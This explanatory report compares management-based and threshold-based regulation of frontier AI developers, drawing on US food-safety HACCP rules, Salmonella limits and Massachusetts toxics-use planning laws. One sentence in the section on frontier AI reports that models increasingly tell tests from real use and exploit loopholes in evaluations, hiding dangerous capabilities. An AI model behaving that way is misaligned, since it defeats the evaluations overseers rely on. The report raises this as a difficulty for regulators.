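# Management-Based and Threshold-Based Regulation of Frontier AI Developers

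## How the two approaches differ and when theory favours each

Management-based regulation and threshold-based regulation are two ways for governments to control risks that companies create. A management-based law requires a firm to analyse its own risks, plan and carry out controls of its own choosing, and keep records. A threshold-based law imposes duties or prohibitions once a measured quantity crosses a fixed line. Governments used both to regulate chemical plants and other older industries long before they applied them to artificial intelligence (AI).

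New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a large AI developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026). The framework must cover ten topics, including outside assessment, cybersecurity and the response to safety incidents. The cited section does not set a limit on risk or specify which safeguards a developer must install.

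The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model presents "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes this presumption as a proxy. Models above the threshold face greater regulatory requirements (DLA Piper, 2025). An official can compare a company's operation count with the threshold without judging how well the company manages its risks, whereas enforcing the New York duty requires reading the company's framework and making that judgement.

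### The AI terms

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. In pretraining, the model learns patterns from a very large body of data. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and improves particular skills. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in both stages, measured in FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies attempt it.

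A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a weapon. A safety framework is a document in which a developer states how it identifies, assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. According to the same report, twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Most did so voluntarily, but a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of the practice by law.

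### Four kinds of rule

*Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a 2018 report by the US National Academies on safety rules for high-hazard industries, sorts rules by two distinctions. A rule can require an action (a means) or a result (an end). It can also target one contributor to a problem (the micro level) or the ultimate problem itself (the macro level). American car safety rules are mostly micro, with hundreds of separate standards for lights, brakes, stability and so on. The fuel economy rule is macro because it sets an average for a carmaker's whole fleet without regulating weight, engine size or aerodynamics.

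| | Means | Ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Micro | **Prescriptive rule.** Install a particular type of valve; build a pipeline from a specified grade of steel. | **Performance standard.** Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a set level; show that everyone can leave a building within a set time. |
| Macro | **Management-based rule.** Analyse threats and risks; run a safety management programme and revise it at regular intervals. | **General duty or liability.** Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards; pay for an oil spill. |

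Some professionals call management-based rules "performance-based", although such rules set no level of performance. They are prescriptive in the ordinary sense of the word, since a firm may not substitute some other activity for the required analysis and planning. The firm does choose the measures that come out of the planning, such as a valve, a procedure or a training course.

Each type of regulation has a typical weakness. Inspectors can easily check compliance with a prescriptive rule, but the rule targets actions far removed from the harm and gives firms little room to use a better method. A performance standard targets something closer to the harm, but it requires a way to measure the result reliably and at tolerable cost. Management-based rules do not require that measurement, but they require officials with the expertise to review plans that differ from firm to firm. Liability targets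 the harm itself, but only after it occurs. Firms may underestimate the chance of an accident, and bankruptcy caps what they can pay. The National Academies add that penalties after the event may be unacceptable as the only control on catastrophic harms.

### Three jobs for a threshold

The table has no separate cell for threshold-based regulation. A threshold is a number inside a rule, and it can serve quite different purposes depending on where drafters put it.

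A scope threshold decides which firms or models a law covers. Outside AI, for example, the American rule on chemical accidents applies to a process that involves a listed chemical at or above a specified quantity (eCFR, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*). For flammable liquids and gases, OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (2002) gives the threshold as 10,000 pounds in one location. Plants above the threshold have management-based duties, namely a hazard analysis, written procedures and periodic audits.

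California follows the same pattern. According to the National Law Review, a frontier model is a foundation model (a broad, adaptable AI model) trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training one and had revenues above $500 million in the preceding year. Such a developer has a framework duty almost identical to New York's, as the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) shows. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls this use of a compute threshold an "initial filter", which selects models for closer examination later.

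A trigger threshold calls for extra safeguards or scrutiny once a model crosses it. Developers' safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines as levels of performance or capability "that trigger specific mitigation measures". The European compute threshold is also partly a trigger, because it moves a general-purpose model from lighter duties to heavier ones.

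A limit, such as an emissions cap, sets a level that nobody may exceed. In AI, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed in November 2026 that developers each adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training. A developer would commit not to pass each limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan (2026) responded for the rival developer Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed shared measures but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pachocki's limits also require a judgement about how well a developer manages its models, because someone has to decide when it has reached each milestone.

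The distinction matters because the same crude number can be good enough as a scope threshold but bad as a limit. If a harmless model exceeds a scope threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork, whereas a limit set at the same number would stop the model altogether. The limit would also give false assurance about any dangerous model just below it.

Who sets the thresholds also matters. California and New York fix the scope threshold in statute. Crossing it triggers a management duty, under which each large developer must define its own thresholds for catastrophic capability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes common risk thresholds so that outsiders can compare companies and audit them against the same standard.

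### When each kind of rule works

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, ask when a government should prefer one kind of rule to another. They describe a firm as planning, then acting, then producing outputs, which include harms such as pollution and accidents. Management-based rules intervene at the planning stage, prescriptive rules at the acting stage and performance standards at the output stage.

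Officials have to pay for research, monitoring and enforcement, so the choice between kinds of rule depends on which one reaches a given goal at the lowest combined cost to government and firms. If regulating cost nothing, the choice would not matter, because officials could write an infinitely detailed list of required equipment, tax every unit of harm at exactly the right rate, or grade every plan.

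Coglianese and Lazer assume that a firm can usually work out how to reduce its own harms more cheaply than the government can, but that it has too little motive to do so or to reveal what it learns. Whether the government should rely on the firm's knowledge when regulating it depends on two conditions.

The first condition is that the government can measure the output cheaply. Where it can, a performance standard is workable, and firms will find the cheapest way to meet it. The measurement may be indirect, as long as it relies on a proxy that closely tracks the harm. For example, officials can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs, without a detector on the chimney.

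The second condition is that most firms run similar operations on stable technology, so the government can identify a good remedy once and prescribe it for everyone. If firms differ, the same remedy is too strict for some and too lax for others. If the technology keeps changing, prescribing a remedy also discourages firms from looking for a better one.

When neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for management-based regulation. Their examples were food safety, chemical accidents and toxic chemical use. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) uses a simpler example, university and industry laboratories. Each laboratory runs different experiments and produces different chemical wastes, and the mix keeps changing. To write standards for all of them, a regulator would need an enormous amount of detailed information that the people who run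 the laboratories already have, and it would soon go out of date.

This is largely an argument by elimination. It shows that the other kinds of rule will do badly, but not that management-based rules will do well. Coglianese and Lazer accept that the benefits of management-based rules are only potential until the regulator can make firms take public goals seriously in their plans and then carry the plans out.

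### Why a firm would plan honestly

They model that problem as a two-stage choice. The firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost of Cp. If it plans, it learns M, its net payoff from carrying out the plan, and then decides whether to carry it out. Before planning, it knows only the expected payoff, E(M). The government can impose an expected penalty P1 on a firm that does not plan, and P2 on a firm that plans and then does nothing. A firm that has planned will carry out even a loss-making plan if the loss is smaller than P2.

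Setting the penalties to zero shows what the firm would do by itself, and so what the government has to enforce.

| Does the firm expect planning to pay? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the government must enforce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes: E(M) > Cp | Yes: M > 0 | Nothing |
| No: E(M) < Cp | Yes: M > 0 | Planning |
| Yes: E(M) > Cp | No: M < 0 | Implementation |
| No: E(M) < Cp | No: M < 0 | Both |

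Coglianese and Lazer think the last row is probably the most common. They use an example to show a less obvious problem with the third row. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million. E(M) is then $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and that the government will force the firm to spend $2 million on it. E(M) drops to minus $100,000, so the firm does better not to plan.

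An AI developer makes the same calculation when it decides how hard to search for dangerous capabilities, if finding one would require it to delay a release. A rule that enforces the safeguards but not the search gives the developer a reason to search badly.

### The design choices

The regulator's largest choice is what to mandate, which leads to several others, including how specific to be. Massachusetts asks firms for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. The federal Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents lists eight matters that a plant's operating procedures must address, from initial startup to equipment inspections. Vague criteria leave inspectors little to enforce and make it easier for a captured inspector to favour the firm, while detailed criteria remove the flexibility that was the reason for choosing this kind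 of rule. Some agencies keep the binding rule general and put the detail in guidance, although firms may come to treat the guidance as binding.

The government can also choose whether to approve each plan before the firm uses it, keep plans on file without approving them, or look at them only during inspections or after an accident. Canada approves fish processors' safety plans in advance and the United States does not, a difference Coglianese and Lazer attribute to money. Prior approval becomes prohibitively expensive when there are many sites, and the American workplace rule on chemical accidents covered more than 25,000. There are perhaps one or two dozen frontier AI developers, so the number of plans would not be the obstacle, but finding officials able to judge them might be.

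Governments check what firms do after planning by requiring records, sending inspectors, or letting firms hire private auditors. Private auditors can specialise, and they help a small agency's resources go further. But they depend on the firms they audit for their fees, so the government has to monitor the auditors as well as the firms.

Disclosure can add outside pressure. Coglianese and Lazer count a disclosure rule as an elementary form of management-based regulation when it is meant to make managers notice and address the harm their firm causes. But management-based rules don't always require publication. Massachusetts treats toxic chemical plans as proprietary, whereas California and New York make AI developers publish their frameworks.

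Finally, a government can combine different kinds of rules. The National Academies found that rules requiring management systems tend to operate alongside narrower rules aimed at specific sources of risk. A narrower rule can serve as a backstop, a crude fixed limit that applies whatever the firm concludes from its own analysis.

None of these choices solves the problem Coglianese and Lazer warn about in closing. The conditions that stop a government from setting good prescriptive rules and performance standards also make it hard for the government to tell what "good management" is. An official who cannot measure the risk and does not know the remedy has to judge whether a firm's plan for finding and applying one is adequate. The hazards that only the firm's experts could find are also often the easiest for the firm to withhold.

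### Where frontier AI falls

By these two conditions, frontier AI looks like a case for management-based regulation. The output that matters most is a rare catastrophe, and regulators cannot wait for catastrophes to happen so that they can count them. There are few developers and they use fairly similar methods, so the industry is less varied at any one moment than food processing. But the technology keeps changing, and the theory's condition about variation also covers change over time. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues for a management-based approach to AI. The warning about good management applies just as strongly, and how much it matters depends on three difficulties.

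Evaluations are unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world. Models have also more commonly begun to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. This is a problem for a threshold set on a test score, and nearly as serious a problem for a management-based rule, because the developer's risk analysis relies on the same tests.

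The technology also changes faster than rules do. According to the same report, improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from making models larger. A training-compute threshold does not count the computing a model does in use, so it tracks capability less well than it did. The link between fuel and carbon dioxide does not weaken in this way. Management-based rules can adapt without new legislation, and California and New York both require developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. But the officials who read the revised frameworks also have to keep up, and the report warns that the pace of development makes it harder for institutions to build that capacity.

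Firms know more than regulators about their own work, which is the main reason to regulate through their planning and also the main reason to doubt the plans they show. Anthropic acknowledges this imbalance in the summary of its page *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which begins by saying that the world cannot see what is going on inside AI labs. METR, an outside evaluation group, had a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers of the assessment, including regulators, still have to take much of it on trust.

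## Hazard plans and Salmonella limits in American food safety

American food law applies both approaches to some plants. Most meat, poultry, seafood and juice processors must write and follow a safety plan under Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a management-based system. For raw meat and poultry, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) also tests products for the bacterium Salmonella and compares each plant's results with a fixed threshold.

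HACCP began in industry. According to Open Casebook's *Prevention, Inspection, and Risk*, the food company Pillsbury and NASA apparently developed it together, starting in the 1950s, because astronauts needed food that would not make them ill. In 1985 the National Academy of Sciences advised regulators to require HACCP. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required it for seafood in 1995 and for juice in 2001, and the USDA required it for meat and poultry in 1996.

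### One plant's plan

At a plant that slaughters chickens and sells them raw, for example, managers start by listing every step, from the arrival of live birds through scalding, plucking, gutting, washing and chilling, and noting what at each step could make a customer ill. Salmonella is the obvious hazard, since birds carry it in their guts and on their feathers, and it spreads between carcasses through shared water and equipment.

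The managers then look for critical control points, which are steps where a loss of control could leave the food unacceptably dangerous. Suppose they pick the chiller, a tank of cold water containing disinfectant. They set critical limits for it, such as a maximum temperature for birds leaving the tank and a minimum concentration of disinfectant. A worker measures both at regular intervals. When a reading falls outside its limit, the worker holds the affected birds for treatment or disposal, and someone fixes the tank. Less often, the plant verifies that the thermometer is accurate and that these controls keep bacteria down. It records all of this for government inspectors.

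The temperature and the disinfectant reading are proxies for bacterial contamination. Unnevehr and Jensen (1998) explain in *The Economic Implications of Using HACCP as a Food Safety Regulatory Standard* that testing food for bacteria is expensive, the results may come too late, and most samples of most foods are clean. A thermometer is cheap and gives a reading immediately.

The law requires each of these steps, but the firm decides the specifics. Unnevehr and Jensen note that managers weigh safety against cost and product quality when they choose control points and limits. The firm therefore sets the many thresholds in its HACCP plan, much as large AI developers in California and New York define their own capability thresholds.

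The firm's freedom is limited. According to the 10 July 2026 *Constituent Update* from the USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), a control point is "validated" only if the plant has scientific support for the treatment and has shown that it can carry out the treatment under its own conditions. Once a plant has adopted a plan, inspectors hold the plant to it.

### The 1996 rule and Supreme Beef

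The USDA issued its meat and poultry rule in July 1996, a few years after contaminated fast-food hamburgers killed several people. The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* quotes the agency as admitting at the time that it was "without the knowledge to predict the effectiveness of the requirements". That may be one reason the rule also set a Salmonella performance standard for seven kinds of raw product, rather than relying on plans alone.

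*The Interplay of Regulation and Market Incentives in Providing Food Safety* (Ollinger and Moore, 2009) describes how the Salmonella standard worked. FSIS decided how many positive samples a plant could have based on how common Salmonella was in each product before the rule. Inspectors then took a set of samples from each plant, usually 50 or more. A plant with too many positives had to change its controls and be tested again. After repeated failures, FSIS could suspend inspection, and without inspection a plant cannot ship meat across state lines. In this report's terms, the permitted number of positives was a trigger threshold at the first failure and became a limit only after repeated failures.

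The Salmonella limit was easy for most plants to meet. Of about 2,050 plants tested through 1999, roughly 100 failed the first set of tests, and 22 of those failed the second. Only one, run by the ground beef company Supreme Beef, failed a third.

When FSIS moved to suspend inspection at Supreme Beef's plant, the company sued. The law allowed the USDA to act against meat prepared under insanitary conditions, and the company argued that the Salmonella in its beef came from the meat it bought. In *Supreme Beef v. USDA* (2001), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit agreed that the Salmonella standard exceeded the USDA's powers, because a test of the finished beef could not distinguish contamination caused by plant conditions from contamination already in the raw material. The court also relied on the view that Salmonella does not make raw meat "adulterated", the legal term for food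 unfit for sale, because ordinary cooking kills the bacteria.

FSIS could still test for Salmonella and treat a failure as a reason to examine a plant's hazard plan more closely. But it could no longer close a plant solely for exceeding the Salmonella limit, so the limit lost most of its force. In 2008 FSIS began publicly posting the Salmonella category of individual plants, starting with young chicken slaughter plants. Bovay (2022), in *Food safety, reputation, and regulation*, reviews studies of this policy that found better test results and less shirking after disclosure.

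The court's legal point was also a fair point about measurement. A standard on outputs works best when the firm controls the output. A grinder has some control because it can choose its suppliers and test what they send, but it has less than a chemical plant has over its emissions.

### What happened to contamination

Contamination was lower in every product after the rule than before it, although contamination in chicken then rose again, reversing much of the improvement. The figures below, from Ollinger and Moore, are the percentages of FSIS samples that tested positive.

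| Product | Before the 1996 rule | 2000 | 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young chickens (carcasses) | 20.0 | 9.1 | 16.3 |
| Market hogs (carcasses) | 8.7 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Cows and bulls (carcasses) | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Steers and heifers (carcasses) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Ground beef | 7.5 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Ground chicken | 44.6 | 13.8 | 32.4 |
| Ground turkey | 49.9 | 25.7 | 23.2 |

These numbers cannot show what effect the plans had. FSIS warned against comparing the totals over time, because season, weather and plant location affect them. Large buyers were also tightening their own requirements in the same years. In 2001 about 45% of meat plants and 66% of poultry plants had contracts stricter than the government's rules, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Regulation, Market Signals, and the Provision of Food Safety*.

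Ollinger and Moore tried to separate the two influences. They linked government test results for 342 plants to inspection records and to a survey of each plant's equipment and contracts, with nearly all the data from 2000. They ran a regression for each of four products (cattle carcasses, hog carcasses, chicken carcasses and ground beef) to see which features were associated with a lower share of samples testing positive for Salmonella.

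To compare features, they asked how much Salmonella would change if each one improved by 20%:

percentage change in Salmonella = β × 0.20 × (mean of the feature) ÷ (mean Salmonella share)

In ground beef plants, a 20% cut in the rate of HACCP violations was associated with about 7% less Salmonella. Ollinger and Moore added up the effects of required procedures and of everything managers did beyond them, adjusting for what each plant had actually done. Required procedures accounted for about a third of the reduction in Salmonella, and managers' other actions for about two-thirds. Nearly half of the managers' share came from contracts in which a big customer offered a better price or guaranteed purchases in return for safer meat.

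Plants varied widely around this average. Required procedures accounted for more than half of food safety control in about a quarter of plants, and all of it in some. These plants tended to take few measures of their own, and a plant has little commercial reason to take any when it sells unbranded meat that is mixed with meat from other plants.

The study behind the one-third figure shows that plants with fewer violations had less Salmonella. It does not directly show that the rule reduced Salmonella, because every plant was under the rule by 2000 and the study had no plants without hazard plans for comparison. The "required procedures" also include cleaning tasks that long predate 1996, so HACCP's own share is smaller than a third.

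The market does not account for all of the two-thirds, because Ollinger and Moore count any step beyond the required procedures as a management action, including steps a plant took to pass the government's Salmonella test. The Economic Research Service later attributed the whole two-thirds to "market signals", which leaves out the effect of that performance standard.

The arithmetic also has weaknesses, so the split between a third and two-thirds is best taken as a rough guide. Ollinger and Moore kept statistically insignificant estimates when they pointed in the expected direction and dropped estimates that pointed the other way. One reviewer warned that this could bias the results. For cattle, the formula implies that a 20% increase in all the management actions would cut Salmonella by nearly 400%, which is impossible. Ollinger and Moore reply that only the relative sizes matter, which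 is reasonable but doesn't fully resolve the problem.

### Illness after the juice and seafood rules

The juice rule, which followed a 1996 outbreak of E. coli O157:H7 in juice, allows a more direct test because researchers have compared illness before and after it. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, used national data on foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008. They measured the change in juice-related illness after the rule and subtracted the change over the same period in a comparison group that the rule did not affect, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes trends common to both, such as better reporting. They found that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year.

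This is better evidence than the meat study because it measures illness, which is what the public cares about, and compares the outcome under the rule with an estimate of what would have happened without it. But it evaluates the whole juice rule, which required more than planning. Processors also had to meet a performance standard by treating juice to cut the most relevant germ by a factor of 100,000. A participant in the FDA's discussions objected in the Mercatus Center's account that "The solution was not HACCP, it was pasteurization." A plan may well have helped processors to pasteurise reliably, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of planning from that of pasteurisation.

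Buzby and Crutchfield report that in July 1998 the FDA also finalised a requirement for warning labels on untreated juice. The labels could have led some processors to start treating their juice before the HACCP rule applied to them, which makes it harder to separate the effects of the two rules by date. Outbreaks are also few and uneven, so one large outbreak in the early years could change the estimate considerably.

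A hazard plan may not reduce illness if processors have no effective treatment to include in it, as the FDA's seafood rule illustrates. Williams (2015), in *Regulations Implementing the Food Safety Modernization Act*, recounts that the FDA expected half the rule's benefit to come from fewer infections with Vibrio vulnificus, a bacterium in raw Gulf of Mexico oysters. The agency forecast that cases would fall from 60 a year to between 30 and 48, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 113 in 2011. Restaurants serve these oysters raw soon after harvest, so processors had no step at which they could kill the bacteria. The forecast was badly wrong, although cases might have risen further without the rule.

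### Objections to the plans

Critics say that a plant can keep perfect records and still be dirty. William Sperber, an early user of HACCP at Pillsbury, wrote that outbreaks rarely result from failures of HACCP itself and more often result from failures of cleaning or management commitment. Williams cites research finding that complying with HACCP did not necessarily improve seafood plants' compliance with sanitation standards. Ollinger and Moore's results partly counter this criticism. In cattle, ground beef and chicken plants, more HACCP violations were associated with more Salmonella, so the inspectors' reports contained information about safety. They found no such link in hog plants.

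The objection that HACCP burdens small plants is harder to answer. A laboratory costs about the same whether a plant handles a thousand birds or a million, and Ollinger and Moore found that larger slaughter plants had less Salmonella. Defenders point out that HACCP is flexible and that its required tasks need labour but no new equipment. The FDA expected HACCP for juice to have recurring costs of $23 million a year. Dividing that by Minor and Parrett's estimate of illnesses prevented gives $45,000 to $50,000 per illness, which looks expensive unless many of those illnesses were severe or many more went unreported.

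A third complaint is that HACCP weakens inspection, because officials read the company's records instead of watching the production line. Unnevehr and Jensen see lower enforcement costs as one reason governments like the system, but they add that someone must verify that a plan reduces risk. The government's own Salmonella tests do this for raw meat and poultry, if it runs them well. In February 2026, FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026) reported that more than 4,000 samples from the previous summer had never reached the agency's main database, which made some plants' published categories inaccurate.

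### The 2024 proposal and its withdrawal

The share of chicken samples with Salmonella fell by more than half between 2017 and 2021, but the rate of human infection stayed flat, according to Marler in *USDA/FSIS Would Rather Measure Salmonella Than Call It What It Is*. Marler is a lawyer who has petitioned FSIS for stricter limits, but the agency cited the same pattern as its reason for seeking a new approach.

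Poultry's limited share of cases may explain some of the gap. Marler attributes about a quarter of foodborne Salmonella cases to poultry, so even halving the illness from poultry would lower the total by only an eighth. The test probably contributed too. It recorded whether a sample contained any Salmonella, but did not count the bacteria or distinguish the strains that put people in hospital from those that rarely make anyone ill, so a plant could improve its score without removing much of the danger.

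In August 2024 FSIS proposed to fix this with a limit based on both quantity and strain. The quantity was 10 colony-forming units (roughly, living bacteria) per gram or millilitre, as Henderson (2026) reports in *USDA-FSIS Describes Vision for Science-Based Approach to Reducing Salmonella in Poultry*. Raw chicken and ground turkey that breached the limit would have counted as adulterated. This would also have avoided the problem raised by *Supreme Beef*, because FSIS does not have to show that a plant was insanitary if the meat itself is illegal to sell. FSIS already treated E. coli O157:H7 this way. The proposal would also have strengthened the management-based rules by requiring every poultry slaughter plant to monitor bacteria at two points on the line and send its results to the agency.

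FSIS withdrew the proposal on 25 April 2025. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), the agency received 7,089 comments, most of them from letter-writing campaigns, and there were disputes over its legal authority, the chosen levels and strains, the science and the cost to small producers. At a public meeting in January 2026, industry groups argued that a naturally occurring organism should not count as an adulterant, while consumer groups asked the agency to bring the proposal back.

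A narrower limit has stalled too. In 2024 FSIS set a limit of 1 colony-forming unit per gram for raw breaded and stuffed chicken, but in December 2025 it postponed enforcement indefinitely. The Daily Intake's *Consumer Reports Requests USDA to Release Information Regarding Salmonella Testing* (2026) reports that the USDA now says testing methods it once accepted produce too many false positives, especially at low levels of contamination. Lower limits require more accurate tests. Under the old standard, a false positive added one to a plant's tally, but under this limit it could condemn a batch of food.

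The latest step is a voluntary pilot, which FSIS invited poultry plants to join in June 2026. Participating plants either measure Salmonella at several points along the line or add a validated control point to their HACCP plans. Food Safety Magazine's *USDA-FSIS Announces Pilot Program to Evaluate Salmonella Control Strategies in Raw Poultry* (2026) reports that FSIS will judge these plants on a period starting at 13 weeks, instead of the usual 52, and will consider requests to test less often. A shorter period shows sooner whether a change has worked, but it includes fewer samples. With one sample a week, a plant where a tenth of the birds carry Salmonella has about a one-in-four chance of no positive samples over 13 weeks, and less than a one-in-200 chance over 52.

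Marler objects that the pilot collects data without committing FSIS to any limit. ProFood World's *FSIS Shifts Salmonella Testing Toward Quantification* reports that in August the agency described a wider plan to move its testing towards counting bacteria and identifying the most dangerous strains. The older performance standards remain, and FSIS still publishes each plant's category.

### Why measurement was possible

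Food regulators can debate these results because they have data on outcomes. Salmonella infects roughly 1.35 million Americans a year, so an effective rule should eventually lower the illness figures measurably, even though those figures are imprecise. Bovay, for example, cites an estimate of 48 million foodborne illnesses of all kinds a year, with a range from 26 million to 74 million.

Testing is also cheap enough to be practical, because 50 samples can give a fair idea of how well a plant controls its process without anyone checking every chicken. A wrong result on one sample does little harm. The regulators also knew which organism they were looking for, so they could measure how common it was before the 1996 rule took effect, use that baseline to set the standard, and repeat the same test at the same plants. Even with these advantages, they took about two decades to conclude that the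 number of positive samples was a poor guide to how many people would fall ill.

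## Toxic chemical planning laws in American states

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 requires factories to study how to use fewer toxic chemicals and write a plan for doing so, but they do not have to carry out the plan. This makes it easier to tell what planning itself achieved than under the food safety rules, because food processors have to follow their hazard plans and the juice rule also specified how many germs to kill.

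The law grew out of a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases in Woburn, which many residents blamed on toxic contamination. By the late 1980s, as Coglianese and Nash recount, the campaign group MassPIRG looked likely to win a law banning or phasing out a broad range of chemicals. Industry negotiated to avoid the bans, and the legislature unanimously passed a planning law instead. Fourteen states adopted such laws.

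### What a factory has to do

A factory that cleans metal parts with 40,000 pounds of a toxic solvent a year has to report its chemical use to the state, pay a fee and update its plan every two years, according to *Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA)*, a summary from TURI, the institute that supports the programme.

Massachusetts General Court's *Section 11*, the planning section of the statute, lists what the plan must contain. For each production unit, managers work out how much of each chemical they use, how much becomes waste or emissions, and how those amounts are likely to change. They evaluate the cost and technical feasibility of equipment, procedures and training that might reduce the use. Then they list the changes they intend to make, with a schedule and the expected costs and savings of each. Six months before the deadline, they must also ask all employees for suggestions.

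In Massachusetts, a state-licensed planner certifies that the plan meets the state's criteria. The planner can work for the factory, since MassDEP, the state's environmental agency, licenses some planners to certify plans only for facilities that employ them. The plan stays at the factory, where officials can ask to see it. The state receives a summary, which the public can read.

In Coglianese and Lazer's model, this law sets P2 (the expected penalty for planning and then doing nothing) to zero. If toxic releases fell anyway, a government can change what firms do without requiring them to achieve a particular result.

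### Whether releases fell

Researchers can study the effects of these laws using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database that Congress created in 1986 after the chemical disaster in Bhopal, India. Factories report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release to air, water and land or send elsewhere as waste. Reported releases fell by 45% nationally between 1988 and 1995, so a fall in Massachusetts would not by itself show that planning worked.

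Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those under planning laws, which 14 states adopted in the 1990s, with those elsewhere. She examined the change in total pounds released, the use of pollution-prevention measures, and the number of chemicals each plant reported. Releases fell more at plants under the laws, and these plants were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing a process or material.

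The effect was large on average. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, by Coglianese and Nash, summarises a companion chapter in which Bennear found that plants under planning laws cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants. But an average in pounds depends heavily on the biggest polluters. In 1999, 50 of the 21,000 facilities in the inventory accounted for 31% of all releases. The figure also counts a pound of a mild irritant the same as a pound of a potent carcinogen.

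States that pass planning laws may differ from other states in ways that also affect pollution. In a study of 40 states, Kraft, Abel and Stephan found that the share of residents who belonged to conservation groups was the strongest predictor of how many factories cut releases relative to how many increased them. The study appears in *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), a volume of workshop papers from the federal Environmental Protection Agency. Bennear followed the same plants over time, which can remove fixed differences between states but cannot fully rule out that the adopting states were already improving faster.

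The laws also did more than require plans. In Massachusetts, the fees pay for training, grants and technical help, which could reduce pollution even if nobody learned anything from planning. Bennear's estimate covers the laws as a whole, though they are still much closer to a pure planning requirement than the juice rule was.

### Why an unenforced plan might work, and then stop working

Looking for savings costs money, as Coglianese and Nash point out, so managers may never start unless the law requires it. Once they have looked, the company has every reason to adopt any measure that pays for itself.

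CommonWealth Beacon's *Chemical Reaction* reports, for example, that the manufacturer Acushnet once spent $20,000 a year on trichloroethylene, a toxic solvent, to clean oil off metal rings. It switched to a water-based cleaner that cost less and worked just as well. Its director of environmental affairs credits the law with pushing the company further, but Acushnet had already committed to environmental planning when the law passed and might have found the cleaner anyway.

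Planning can also change what managers notice. In *Program Assessment at the 20 Year Mark*, a survey of factories under the Massachusetts law, the benefits factories reported most often were greater management attention to environmental practices, better worker health and safety, and financial savings. Because these benefits are self-reported, they are better evidence of how planning might work than of how much it achieved.

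The same explanation is a reason to expect the effect to fade. A factory can replace its solvent with a cheaper cleaner only once. After managers have made the changes that save money, they will mostly find changes that cost money when they next update the plan, and the law does not require them to adopt those. Campbell and Levenstein, in *Low Hanging Fruit*, interviewed toxics use reduction planners and concluded that planning had led to only limited change. The factories in the 20-year survey named technical feasibility, cost, product quality and customers' requirements as their main obstacles, and writing another plan does not remove any of these.

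The statute allows for diminishing returns from repeated planning. After one plan and two updates, a factory may adopt a general environmental management system instead, or use every other planning round to look for ways to save energy, water or materials.

However, Coglianese and Nash report a suggestion that the largest effects could come late, because information from a plan takes time to reach the engineers who design the next product or production line. An average difference between two groups of plants cannot show whether this happens, since a single round of cuts could produce the same average as steady improvement.

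The evidence supports planning duties most strongly where firms are likely to find improvements they will want to make. In *The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act*, Nash (2012) suggests the law as a model for nanomaterials because planning generates information when regulators lack definitive knowledge of the risk. The point about information seems right, but if the safer option is expensive, the government will probably also need a way to make firms adopt it.

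### How the reporting line distorts the record

The inventory has its own scope threshold. Under the federal rules, a factory reports a chemical only if it manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in another way, such as cleaning. Massachusetts is stricter. Once a factory exceeds a federal threshold for one chemical, it must report any other listed chemical if it handles more than 10,000 pounds of it in total.

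These thresholds apply to the amount of a chemical a factory *uses*, while the public and most researchers look at the amount it *releases*. In Massachusetts, a chemical that falls below the threshold is also exempt from the factory's planning duty. A factory slightly above the threshold can therefore avoid work by using slightly less of the chemical, much as an AI developer might keep a training run just under a compute threshold.

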